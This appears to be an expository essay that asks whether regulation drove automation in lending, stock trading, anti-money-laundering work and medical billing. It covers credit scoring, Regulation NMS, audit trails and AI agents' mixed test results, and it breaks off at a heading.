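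The settlement is weaker evidence that oversight causes automation than it first appears. First American bought Deposit Guaranty in May 1998 and immediately began replacing its lending process with First American's own, more than a year before the settlement. The agreement therefore kept in place, at least for a few years, a change that the merger had started. The new process also still involved many people. Senior underwriters took a second look at every refusal, and a committee reviewed the decisions each week. Discretion had moved from the branches to headquarters, where fewer people had it and others checked how they used it.

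Several contributors to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) defended this kind of second review. Kevin Stein of the California Reinvestment Committee, a coalition of community groups, wanted senior staff to reconsider people with low scores and count their rent and utility payment records. Chris Aldridge of Fifth Third Bank described weekly meetings to review every mortgage the bank had refused to a minority applicant. The economist Stanley Longhofer gave an example very close to the baker's, of an applicant who had fallen behind on payments because of a medical problem but had since recovered. Such cases are too rare or too particular for a scoring model to learn from. Longhofer argued that if lenders stopped using human judgment, they would have to refuse the unclear cases or accept more bad loans and charge everyone more. Either choice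 would hurt poorer and minority applicants most.

Michael LaCour-Little of Wells Fargo Home Mortgage saw frequent overrides as a possible sign that the score was missing an important factor and needed rebuilding. On this view, officers who record their reasons for overriding a score help improve the next version, which then needs fewer overrides. There is less evidence about whether overrides are usually mistakes. Rona-Tas describes a few studies in which loans that officers approved despite low scores performed poorly. But a fair test would compare these borrowers with those just above the cutoff, and would also include people whom officers refused despite good scores.

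### Mortgages as a comparison

The history of mortgages suggests that a ban on discrimination was not enough to make lenders adopt credit scoring. The Fair Housing Act covered mortgages from 1968, six years before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but mortgage lenders adopted scoring only in the mid-1990s. Stores and credit card companies adopted it much earlier. They made large numbers of small loans, on which a long interview could cost more than the lender earned. A mortgage is big enough to pay for an underwriter's time, and the house protects the lender if the borrower defaults.

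The push for scoring in mortgage lending came in 1995 from Freddie Mac. Like Fannie Mae, it is a federally chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac told its partner lenders about the advantages of scoring, and the two companies' programs, Loan Prospector and Desktop Underwriter, spread through the industry. These programs judged each application using the repayment history of hundreds of thousands of earlier mortgages. According to Poon, the companies also wanted scores to keep mortgage brokers in check. A company that buys loans in bulk can't interview the borrowers, so it needs standard information for much the same reason as an examiner does. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted it because they were buying the loans and had money at risk, and no anti-discrimination agency had told them to ask for it.

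Even then, according to Longhofer, lenders sorted applications into Yes, No and Maybe, and gave the Maybes to human underwriters. The software could weigh combinations of facts, such as a spotless recent record against missed payments two years earlier, so it left the underwriters with a smaller pile of unusual cases.

### How much the law explains

Neither the Act nor Regulation B required lenders to use scoring. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2014), which took over the regulation in 2011, confirms that the rules apply to every method of judging applicants. BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B* (2004) explains that the standard for "statistically sound" systems matters only if a system considers the applicant's age. Desktop Underwriter ignored age, so it didn't have to meet the standard. Under Regulation B, an automated system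 that doesn't meet it simply counts as judgmental. This makes it difficult to read the standard as a general government endorsement of scoring.

Other developments also encouraged lenders to adopt credit scoring. In 1958 Bank of America and Chase Manhattan launched general-purpose credit cards. Card companies needed huge numbers of customers and used short forms that asked for a few standard facts. Rona-Tas argues that scoring made cards cheaper to issue, which helped both to spread after 1974. Computers and electronic records improved over the same period. Rona-Tas also notes that sellers promoted scoring mainly as a more accurate way to predict repayment, with protection against lawsuits a lesser selling point.

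Scoring also spread quickly in other countries, where Regulation B generally doesn't apply. Rona-Tas credits the card networks, which expected their partner banks to use it. He also expected international rules on bank risk to encourage its use. Because foreign lenders were adopting a product that American companies had already developed, we can't infer from their experience how fast American lenders would have adopted scoring without the Act, though it suggests they would have done so eventually. The history contradicts the strong claim that oversight caused the automation, but there is reasonable support for the moderate claim that the law sped it up in the late 1970s, when lenders' own advisers were recommending scorecards as legal protection.

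### The duty to give reasons

Regulation B also slowed some kinds of automation, because a lender that refuses an application has to give the notice that the CFPB prescribes and, either at once or on request, specific reasons. Under the rule, as quoted in *reg b adverse action*, a thread on a forum for bank compliance staff, it isn't enough to say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The CFPB's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

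With a simple scorecard, a lender can find the reasons by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from the maximum. The baker scored 22 points below the maximum for late payments, 8 below for debts and 7 below for income, and got full marks for years in business. The lender can list late payments first, then debts and income.

Unlike a scorecard, which adds up points, a neural network combines the inputs through many layers of calculation, so a late payment may count heavily for one applicant and hardly at all for another. Marron cites researchers who found that neural networks were good at finding hidden patterns in credit data but too opaque to provide the explanations that American law requires. The duty to give reasons therefore favored simple scorecards over some potentially more accurate models.

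How much this requirement slows lenders down depends on what counts as a reason. Under the commentary, a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, and may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. This is a weaker standard than the one Marron describes, in which a refusal has to make intuitive sense to the applicant. The baker would learn that late payments had hurt her application, but not how much, or whether evidence of her husband's illness would have helped. A lender could use a very complicated model and still comply if it correctly identified the facts that led to each refusal, but it would break the rule if it named the wrong facts, however plausible they were.

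### The 2026 changes

In April 2026 the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test from the regulation, effective 90 days after publication. The CFPB also deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged under the test. It reasoned that the Act bans discrimination based on certain characteristics but has no wording about the effects of a lender's practices. It also worried that the test discouraged lenders from trying new or cheaper methods.

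Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) objected that it would upend five decades of policy. Other opponents argued that the spread of AI made the effects test more important. A model that is not given an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often if it relies on facts correlated with race, even if nobody at the bank intended it to.

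Lenders that use AI still can't deliberately treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, and the 2026 rule didn't exempt them from giving reasons for refusals. The sample refusal notices were still in *Appendix C to Part 1002* of the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court in 2015 allowed claims based on unequal effects. The Federal Housing Finance Agency has rules on how Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must test and approve credit score models from outside companies.

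Outside mortgages, though, the change probably makes automated lending less legally risky than lending by officers. Regulators can still accuse a bank of intentional discrimination if its officers override scores in favor of white applicants, as they did with Deposit Guaranty. But the CFPB no longer regards a similar gap as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if a model produces it unintentionally. Lenders also have less reason to measure how their models affect different groups, so outsiders may find it harder to see what those models are doing. Looser oversight in 2026 may therefore encourage lenders to automate, as closer oversight did in the 1970s.

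## Stock trading in the United States: audit trails, quotation rules and the decline of floor trading

American credit law made it riskier for lenders to rely on loan officers, but it never required them to use a machine. Stock market regulators came closer to requiring automation. In 2005 they adopted a rule that protected price quotations a computer could act on at once, but not those that needed a person to respond. They had already begun requiring firms to keep detailed electronic records of orders. Both kinds of rule came while computers were replacing people in trading, but they probably didn't contribute equally to that change.

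On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), each stock had a specialist, a trader who ran the market in it. Brokers brought customers' orders to the specialist's post and called out prices. The specialist matched buyers with sellers, kept a book of orders waiting for a better price, and announced the best prices available. If a seller couldn't find a buyer, the specialist often bought the shares, hoping to sell them later.

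Nasdaq had no floor, and several competing dealers, called market makers, posted prices for each stock on a shared screen. Each dealer bought at one price, the bid, and sold at a higher price, the offer, earning the difference, or spread. Brokers often telephoned a dealer to trade. Specialists and market makers both had to judge how many shares they could safely hold and how far to move the price after a large order.

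### The Nasdaq dealers and the first order audit trail

In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published the results of an investigation into Nasdaq dealers. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but dealers quoted many stocks only in even eighths, such as $20¼ or $20½ and never $20⅜. The narrowest spread in those stocks was therefore 25 cents instead of 12.5 cents. For an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again, the difference was $125. Dealers who broke the convention sometimes faced harassment, or others refused to trade with them. Many dealers also failed to honor their quotations or reported trades late, and the late reports made trades appear in the wrong order in the public record.

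The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which was supposed to police its members, knew of evidence of the pricing convention by 1990 but did not investigate properly. It settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings, and committed $100 million to better surveillance, including an improved audit trail, and to more staff for examinations and enforcement. Closer oversight thus created some jobs at first, though for people who checked trades.

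Later in 1996 the SEC adopted the Order Handling Rules. If a customer bid more for a stock than the dealer did, the dealer generally had to show the customer's price to the market. The rules also helped bring prices from electronic communications networks (ECNs), which match customers' orders by computer, into the public quotations. An ECN could now attract business by displaying a better price than the dealers'.

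The audit trail became the Order Audit Trail System (OATS), which the SEC approved in March 1998. The NASD's *SEC Approves New Order Audit Trail System (OATS)* (1998) lists what firms had to record electronically for each order in a Nasdaq stock, including an order number, the stock's symbol, the number of shares, whether the customer was buying or selling, any price limit, how long the order was good for and any special instructions. Firms also had to record when they received the order, to the second, and when they passed it on, changed, canceled or executed it. They sent these records to the NASD the same day and had to set their clocks by a common source.

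Suppose a customer asks a dealer at 10:14:05 to buy 500 shares for no more than $20 each. At 10:14:20 the dealer buys 500 shares at $20 for itself and leaves the customer's order unfilled. The NASD combined OATS order records with reports of completed trades, so an investigator could put the two events in order and ask the dealer to explain. Before OATS, the investigator would have had to rely on whatever the firm had written down.

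OATS recorded little about how a dealer decided on a price, and it exempted orders that a trading desk originated in routine market making. A programmer could have used the records to learn how orders moved through a firm, but not how a skilled dealer judged risk. Firms also sent the records to the regulator, so a company building trading software couldn't simply study its competitors' files.

The timetable also counts against OATS as a cause of automation. The requirements applied to electronic orders in March and August 1999, but to manual orders only from July 2000. Firms then had to report only certain items about manual orders, generally those that staff would already have when an order came in. The NASD had fitted its audit trail to systems that many firms were already using. Typing up telephone orders for the NASD must have made manual trading somewhat more expensive, but the later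 deadline and shorter list reduced the effect.

### Why a manual quotation lost its value

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, a set of rules for the "national market system" that Congress had ordered thirty years earlier. Its central provision, Rule 611, requires trading venues to have procedures for preventing trade-throughs, in which one venue executes an order at a worse price than another is displaying. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) explains that the rule protects a quotation only if it is "immediately and automatically accessible". Earlier trade-through rules had also protected manual quotations.

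Suppose a floor exchange displays 500 shares for sale at $20.00, an automated exchange displays 500 at $20.01, and a buyer sends the automated exchange an order for 500 shares. Under the earlier rules, the automated exchange was supposed to respect the floor's better price, even if the buyer then had to wait for a specialist to respond. Under Rule 611, it can fill the order at $20.01 at once if the floor's quotation is manual. If the floor exchange automates its quotation, the $20.00 price becomes protected, and the other exchange has to match it, send the order to the floor exchange, or return the order to the broker.

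The buyer could still try the floor to save $5. But by the time the specialist answered, someone else might have bought the shares, and the automated exchange's price might have risen to $20.03. The buyer would then pay $10 more than by trading immediately. With these numbers, trying the floor would save money on average only if it succeeded more than two-thirds of the time. Sellers on the floor could therefore offer the best price in the country and still find no buyer, which gave them a reason to send their orders elsewhere.

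### The New York Stock Exchange after 2005

People on the NYSE floor handled most trading in NYSE-listed stocks manually until October 2006, when the exchange began to offer fully automated access to its displayed quotations. The SEC (2010), in a review of market structure, called the adoption of Regulation NMS "an important impetus" for this change. The review compared trading in NYSE-listed stocks before and after it:

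| | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading volume | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| NYSE's average time to execute a small order that could trade at once | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Shares traded per day, all venues | 2.1 billion | 5.9 billion (January–October) |
| Trades per day, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (January–October) |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares (January–October) |

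The exchange's volume works out at about 1.7 billion shares a day in 2005 and 1.5 billion in 2009, a fall of only about a tenth. Its market share fell much further because total volume nearly tripled over the same period and its rivals took nearly all the growth.

An average execution time of 0.7 seconds is too short for a specialist to read an order, think about it and respond, so computers must have been executing most small orders. The exchange was trading almost as many shares as before, but far fewer of those trades needed a person. These figures don't measure employment, however. Market share would be a particularly poor way to estimate how many specialists, brokers and clerks left, because the floor could have lost most of its work even if the exchange had kept all its customers.

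Proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, took over part of the specialists' role by giving other traders someone to trade with. They used computers to submit large numbers of buy and sell orders, often canceling a very high percentage of them, and some kept their servers next to the exchange's own. Many exchanges paid these firms a small rebate when another trader accepted one of their prices.

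### How much the rules explain

OATS made trading visible to a regulator, and its requirements were largely the same whether a person or a computer handled the order. Rule 611 of Regulation NMS gave an exchange more business if its quotations were automated, whether or not outsiders could see how the exchange worked. It didn't require anyone to record or justify a decision. So although the rule is good evidence that regulation can encourage automation, it is poor evidence that legibility does.

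The Order Handling Rules fall between the two. They made prices visible to other traders as well as to the SEC, and software can use public prices in a way it couldn't use confidential audit records. A program that searches for the best price needs every venue to display its prices in a common format. The rules therefore provided some of the data that automated trading needed, as standard loan forms could for lending software.

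By January 2010, according to the SEC, Nasdaq stocks had been trading "in a highly automated fashion" at many venues for more than a decade. This began years before Rule 611 existed, so automated trading in general didn't depend on the rule. NYSE-listed stocks remained mostly manual for much longer, under rules that made other markets respect the floor's quotations. Some of Rule 611's apparent effect may therefore have come from ending a delay that earlier regulation had caused.

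Rule 611 took an advantage away from manual quotations and gave one to automated quotations, and the SEC's figures can't separate the two effects. If the SEC had instead scrapped trade-through protection altogether in 2005, the automated exchange in the example could still have sold at $20.01 and ignored the floor's $20.00, so floor traders would have been just as exposed. But the NYSE would have had less to gain from automating, because other exchanges could have ignored its automated quotations too.

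The main rival explanation is that floor trading was already doomed because ECNs were faster and there were too many orders for people to handle. The SEC gives this explanation considerable support. It names the continual evolution of trading technology as "a primary driver and enabler" of the change, and regulation as a further influence. Congress had also expected technology to change trading when it ordered the national market system in 1975, finding that new data processing and communications techniques could make markets more efficient.

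Automation probably caused much of the growth in trades that later made floor trading look unworkable, so rising volume is a weaker explanation for the floor's decline than it appears. In 2005, when the exchange still did most of its trading manually, NYSE-listed stocks changed hands about 124 times a second in total. By 2009 the rate was more than 900 times a second during trading hours, which no group of people could have managed. Much of the increase came from smaller trades. At the 2005 average of 724 shares per trade, the volume of 2009 would have required about 8 million trades a day, rather than the actual 22 million. Computers make it easy to split a large order into many small ones.

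The NYSE would almost certainly have automated eventually, because competition from electronic venues was growing and trading in Nasdaq stocks was already automated. Regulation NMS is still the best explanation for why it did so within about sixteen months of the rule's adoption, and OATS contributed little by comparison. This supports the moderate version of the claim, but only for a rule that directly rewarded automation.

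### The consolidated audit trail

With audit trails, much of the influence ran from automation to oversight, because automation made the existing records inadequate. The Order Audit Trail System (OATS) recorded times to the second, which was enough to catch a dealer who bought shares fifteen seconds after receiving a customer's order. By 2009 some exchanges were responding to orders in less than a millisecond. A computer could place, change and cancel an order many times within one second, and OATS would record the same time for every event.

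Trading had also spread across many venues. An investigator following one large order might have to collect records from several exchanges and ECNs. There were also about 32 dark pools, which are trading systems that don't publish their best prices, and more than 200 dealers that executed customers' orders internally. Venues without public quotations handled about a quarter of all share volume in September 2009. Although regulators had required dealers to display more of their customers' prices, much of the automated market that followed was hidden from ordinary investors.

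In 2010 the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail to keep up with markets that had become electronic. It adopted the requirement, Rule 613, in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in 2016, according to a Federal Register notice reproduced by Bureauify. The system tracks each order across all markets from the time a customer places it to its execution or cancellation. Automated trading came before this database. Similarly, new computer systems led to more formal rules in the government offices that Bovens and Zouridis studied.

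The database has been expensive and unpopular with much of the industry. In July 2025 a federal court invalidated its funding plan after the trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group sued (Bloomberg Law, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). The SEC (2026) opened a comprehensive review of the system in April. On November 20 it proposed to rescind Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still have to report substantially the same information (Randall, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, 2026). The SEC had already stopped collecting personally identifiable information about investors.

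The SEC's proposed rule would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time but let clocks used only for manual orders be off by up to a second, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Even under the stricter standard, two firms' clocks could differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so investigators may be unable to tell which of two computers at different firms acted first. The public can comment on the proposal until January 25, 2027.

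### The proposal to repeal Rule 611

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611. It argued that markets are now "highly automated, interconnected, fast, and competitive" and that better technology has made the rule unnecessary. Brokers can find and reach the best prices without it, and they still have a duty to seek the most favorable terms reasonably available for their customers. The SEC also said the rule raised costs and encouraged trading to spread across too many exchanges. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, who dissented from Regulation NMS as a commissioner in 2005, called the rule "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*.

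Rule 611 was still in force in early December 2026. The comment period on its proposed repeal closed in August, and the SEC has received about 1,200 letters. In October, the SEC's trading director, Jamie Selway, said repeal would be "a Q1 event in all likelihood", meaning the first quarter of 2027 (quoted in Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). Citadel Securities wants to keep the rule and argues that repeal could cost investors money. Five senators have warned that it would raise costs for small investors.

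The dispute is about prices, fees and competition between automated exchanges, and repeal would not restore the floor. In the earlier example, the exchange could sell at $20.01 despite a $20.00 price elsewhere, whether a computer or a person had posted that price. Repeal would remove the legal protection for automated quotations without giving manual ones any new protection. Manual quotations would also still be slow, and traders have spent twenty years building software that relies on responses within a fraction of a second. The specialists' skills would be hard to recover too, since much of what they knew was never in an order record.

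Even repealing the rule cleanly will take work. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group, supports the SEC's aims but has asked the agency to deal with the other rules and plans that still depend on the categories of protected, automated and manual quotations. The association also wants regulators to explain, before the repeal takes effect, how brokers should meet their duty to customers without Rule 611.

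If automated trading survives the repeal, as the SEC clearly expects, its survival won't show how much the rule mattered in 2005. The exchanges might keep their computers because the rule pushed them into a change that is now too difficult to reverse, or because computers would have become dominant even without it. Either way, removing the rule would not be nearly enough to bring back manual trading on its old scale. The SEC would probably also have to make automated exchanges wait for people again, as they did before 2005, and the proposal doesn't include such a requirement.

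## Anti-money-laundering checks in banks: a test of whether documentation reduces staff

Computers took over most of the floor traders' work within a few years, but American banks still employ thousands of people to check for money laundering. The banks have documented this work for decades and have used software to help with it since at least the early 2000s.

Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through the financial system so that they look legal. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to keep records and file reports that help investigators detect it, and Congress has expanded the Act several times since. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the Act, and regulators such as the OCC examine the banks.

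### From a new account to a suspicious activity report

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the procedure in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). If the baker opens an account for her shop, the bank must collect her name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and verify who she is. If the shop is a company, a rule in effect since 2018 also requires the bank to identify a person who runs it and anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it. Staff ask what the business does and how much money will pass through the account. They use her answers to give the account a risk rating, which determines how closely the bank monitors it.

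Banks generally have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and splitting up deposits to avoid such a report is a crime called structuring. In the week before Christmas, a baker deposits $9,400 in cash on each of three days. The bank's software raises an alert because this looks like structuring. An analyst sees that she sells a lot of cakes every December and closes the alert.

If the analyst can't explain the deposits, an investigator examines the account more closely and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. The bank must file one if at least $5,000 is involved and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the Act, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. It keeps a copy of the report for five years and continues to monitor the account. The bank also needs written internal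 controls, independent testing, staff training and a designated compliance officer.

Anti-money-laundering rules standardize what the bank collects and when it must report, but they leave the hardest question, whether there is "reason to suspect" a customer, to someone's judgment.

### Reports and staff

Banks, credit unions and similar institutions now file about thirteen times as many suspicious activity reports as they did in 2000. The figures below come from GAO for 2000 and 2008, Reg Report's *2023 suspicious activity reports on pace to exceed 2022 levels* (2023) and Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

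| Year | Reports filed |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 163,000 |
| 2008 | 732,000 |
| 2022 | 1,828,000 |
| 2025 | 2,193,000 |

Regulators, police and banks gave GAO two main reasons for the early part of this increase. Automated monitoring flagged far more unusual activity than employees had noticed on their own. Regulators had also punished a few banks publicly, which alarmed the others. The Atlanta Fed (2009) adds that some banks may have been filing "defensively", to avoid criticism.

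There doesn't seem to be a public count of compliance staff over the same period. The best single-year figures come from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a group that lobbies for them. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. They employed over 14,000 people on Bank Secrecy Act compliance. Even a count like this may miss people because, according to FinCEN's *Report on Outreach to Large Depository Institutions*, the staff who report fraud at many large banks work in other departments.

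A rough calculation suggests that staffing rose a great deal between 2000 and 2025. Banks spent an average of 21.41 hours on each report, according to a 2024 Bank Policy Institute estimate cited by Consumer Finance Monitor. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) had asked banks to divide the yearly hours of everyone who worked on these reports by the number filed, so the average includes time spent on alerts that did not result in a report. At that rate, the reports filed in 2025 would have taken about 47 million hours. Banks would have spent as many hours in 2000 only if each report had taken about 288 hours. The slowest cases in GAO's study of 11 banks, two suspected frauds against older customers, took about 80 hours each. The institute is a lobby group with an interest in a high figure, and its survey may not represent smaller banks. But even if the true average in 2025 were half as high, staffing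 could have stayed level only if reports in 2000 had taken about 144 hours each.

Examiners may have encouraged hiring directly. In *Testimony of Greg Baer*, Baer complained to senators on behalf of large banks that examiners focused on what they could count, including alerts generated, reports filed and "the number of compliance employees hired". If he was right, a bank that replaced its analysts with software risked looking less diligent, even if the software worked well.

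So documentation and automation can both increase while staff numbers grow. That doesn't mean documentation made each decision harder to automate. The Bank Secrecy Act created much of this work, and there are no comparable American banks outside the Act from which to estimate how many people would have done it without the Act.

### How alerts create work

One community bank in GAO's study had about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Its staff investigated 60 of them and filed nine suspicious activity reports, equal to about 0.1 percent of the alerts. On average, monitoring and investigation made up 83 percent of the studied banks' costs for suspicious activity reporting, while completing and filing the reports made up 7 percent.

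To see how software can add jobs, imagine a bank whose branch employees refer 100 odd transactions a month to its investigators, who find 30 worth reporting. The bank then installs software that produces 4,500 alerts a month. Analysts spend 20 minutes on each and pass 250 to the investigators, who report 150. The other 4,350 alerts, or 97 percent, are false positives, meaning the customer did nothing suspicious. An investigation takes three hours and a report five, and each employee works 150 hours a month.

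| | Referrals from branches | Alert software |
|---|---|---|
| First review | None | 1,500 hours |
| Investigations | 300 hours | 750 hours |
| Reports | 150 hours | 750 hours |
| **Total** | **450 hours** | **3,000 hours** |
| **Staff needed** | **3** | **20** |

The software now detects unusual transactions, which staff used to notice while serving customers, and it finds five times as many worth reporting. Larger banks told GAO that software saved staff time on monitoring. But the alerts create extra work, because someone has to deal with each one.

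The bank could make the software less sensitive, but a false alert takes 20 minutes of an analyst's time, while a missed launderer could lead to a very large penalty. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on TD Bank and two other companies in the year to September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Better technology didn't quickly solve the problem elsewhere either. EY (2018) surveyed banks, mostly in Europe, and found that the share of alerts leading to reports had not improved since 2014.

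### Legal brakes and the changes of 2025 and 2026

A bank can try to reduce false alerts by replacing simple rules with a statistical model, but it must then manage "model risk", the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. Federal regulators issued guidance on this in 2011, and in 2021 they explained how it applied to anti-money-laundering software. Testing a model and documenting the results requires specialists, so the guidance made switching more expensive.

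On April 17, 2026, the regulators withdrew both documents and issued narrower guidance (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They will not criticize banks merely for departing from it, but they can still object when poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law (KPMG, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so fast, and the regulators plan to ask for information about them. Banks that use agents therefore have fewer instructions to follow but know less about how much testing would satisfy an examiner.

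Another obstacle was the expectation that banks would justify decisions not to file a report. FinCEN had encouraged them to write down their reasons. In September 2025 a Treasury under secretary acknowledged complaints that this documentation had become "increasingly onerous", according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. The following month FinCEN and the banking regulators said banks were neither required nor expected to document such decisions. A short statement will usually be enough if a bank chooses to document one, according to the FAQs published by the NCUA (2025), which regulates credit unions. Some lawyers still recommend keeping a record, according to Mondaq's *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*.

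This change could affect automation in opposite ways. It makes AI agents easier to use, because an agent that closes an alert no longer has to write a long justification. But people also write less, so replacing them saves less. Banks that stop recording why they closed alerts will also have fewer examples for training a machine to recognize innocent customers like the baker.

FinCEN can investigate individuals as well as companies, so fear of personal liability might make a compliance officer hesitate to let software close alerts that nobody has read. But all three penalties FinCEN listed for fiscal 2025 were against companies, and there is little evidence about how much this fear has slowed automation.

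In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader change, which would judge programs by how well they combat financial crime rather than by "mere technical compliance". Once a bank had properly set up its program, regulators could bring certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) says the proposal also aims to remove disincentives to using AI. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), says banks would still have to document how they match resources to risks. The banking regulators have proposed matching changes. Any final rule from FinCEN would take effect 12 months after it was issued.

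### What AI agents do now

Regulators have published little about what AI agents do in banks' anti-money-laundering departments, so most of the evidence comes from banks and their suppliers. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says agents have halved the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Verafin, the bank's software supplier, says in a case study that the agents gather information from several systems for sanctions alerts and for extra checks on higher-risk customers. It says the time saved lets investigators do more complex analysis, and doesn't mention job cuts.

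Other banks have been less specific. The chief executive of Pinnacle Financial Partners said in June that the bank had already deployed AI in anti-money-laundering work, according to S&P Global (2026). Howell (2026) lists uses of AI in compliance, including drafting suspicious activity reports, collecting new customers' details and monitoring transactions.

If AI agents halved the time for reviews and investigations at the imaginary bank, its monthly workload would fall from 3,000 hours to 1,875, and it would need 12 or 13 people instead of 20. But if alerts, investigations and reports then all rose by 60 percent, it would need all 20 again. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to cause a surge in reports. The previous generation of software also caused one, so banks can't assume faster investigations will lead to smaller departments.

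Agents also make many mistakes when they handle alerts themselves. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) describes a test of 14 leading models on 79 first-level investigations, published by the software company Bretton AI in December 2026. To pass, a model had to correctly decide whether to escalate the case and also write an accurate, defensible record. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43 percent of the time. When a case involved ten or more other parties, the average pass rate was 13 percent. Eight models missed cases they should have escalated more often than they escalated innocent ones, and missed cases are the more dangerous error for a bank.

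Across all the models, 65 percent of attempts matched the human analysts' decision, but only 28 percent also met the standard for the record. More than half of the attempts that reached the right decision failed because of the written record. In this test, the need to leave a record for overseers made the work harder to automate. That may not last, since developers can train models to write better records. Bretton AI sells such services to banks, so it benefits from showing that general-purpose models aren't enough.

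Agents seem to do best where the procedure is most standardized. Bretton AI (2026) offers to automate repetitive first-level alerts but leaves people in charge of complex cases that "don't fit a template". For checks on business customers, *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026) treats form processing and database lookups as solved problems. According to the paper, the slow part is searching the web, with no fixed list of places to look, for signs that a business has been involved in crime.

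### Whether the old case files made this possible

There is no good public evidence that banks' old case files or written procedures made these agents possible. Standardized alerts may be easier to automate because banks have written down how to handle them, or because they are simple to resolve. To find out, a bank could run the same agent with and without access to these files and procedures, and compare the results.

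The case that mandated customer data makes these checks easier to automate is somewhat stronger. An agent that checks whether a deposit is unusual needs to know what activity the bank expected from the customer, and banks ask customers about this partly because the rules require it. But the agent also needs the transaction history, which any bank would keep anyway. FNBO's agents save time by bringing this information together, which they could do without having learned from past investigations.

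Old case files also have a serious weakness as training material. They record whether an analyst thought a customer was suspicious, but the bank seldom learns whether the analyst was right. In the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 survey, the median bank that kept track had received follow-up inquiries from law enforcement on only 4 percent of its reports. The other 96 percent may still have been useful, because investigators can use a report without telling the bank. Tax investigators found reports or other Bank Secrecy Act filings on the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN. But banks receive little of this information in a form that could correct a model. A model trained on the files would learn to imitate the analysts, including those who reported customers mainly to protect the bank from its examiners.

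## Medical records and billing in the United States: mandated notes and AI scribes

American doctors, like bank analysts, write a great deal for people who may later check their work. A doctor's note helps whoever treats the patient next, but it also has to justify the bill. Software now drafts many of these notes from a recording of the visit, and other software turns notes into billing codes. Unlike the computers that replaced floor traders by doing the trading itself, these tools mostly do the paperwork and leave the diagnosis to the doctor.

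### From a visit to a payment

Suppose the baker goes to her usual doctor with an earache. The doctor writes a note covering her symptoms, the examination, the diagnosis and the treatment plan. The doctor or a medical coder then picks a diagnosis code from the ICD and a visit code from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), a list that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The practice sends the codes to her insurer, which pays the rate for them and may ask to see the note.

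Office visits by returning patients have five billing levels. Billing a visit one level higher might bring in $10 to $40 more, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing*, an analysis of insurance claims. The note has to support the level. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020) from CMS, the agency that runs the federal Medicare program, includes the principle "If it is not documented, it has not been done." A doctor who looked at a patient's throat but forgot to write it down can't count the exam toward the bill.

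Insurers mainly pay hospitals a single amount per stay, based on the patient's diagnosis group. Extra diagnoses can move the stay into a better-paid tier, as the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, explains in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. Private Medicare Advantage plans also receive more money for members with more recorded illnesses, so both hospitals and insurers can gain from a fuller record.

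### Counting the parts of a visit

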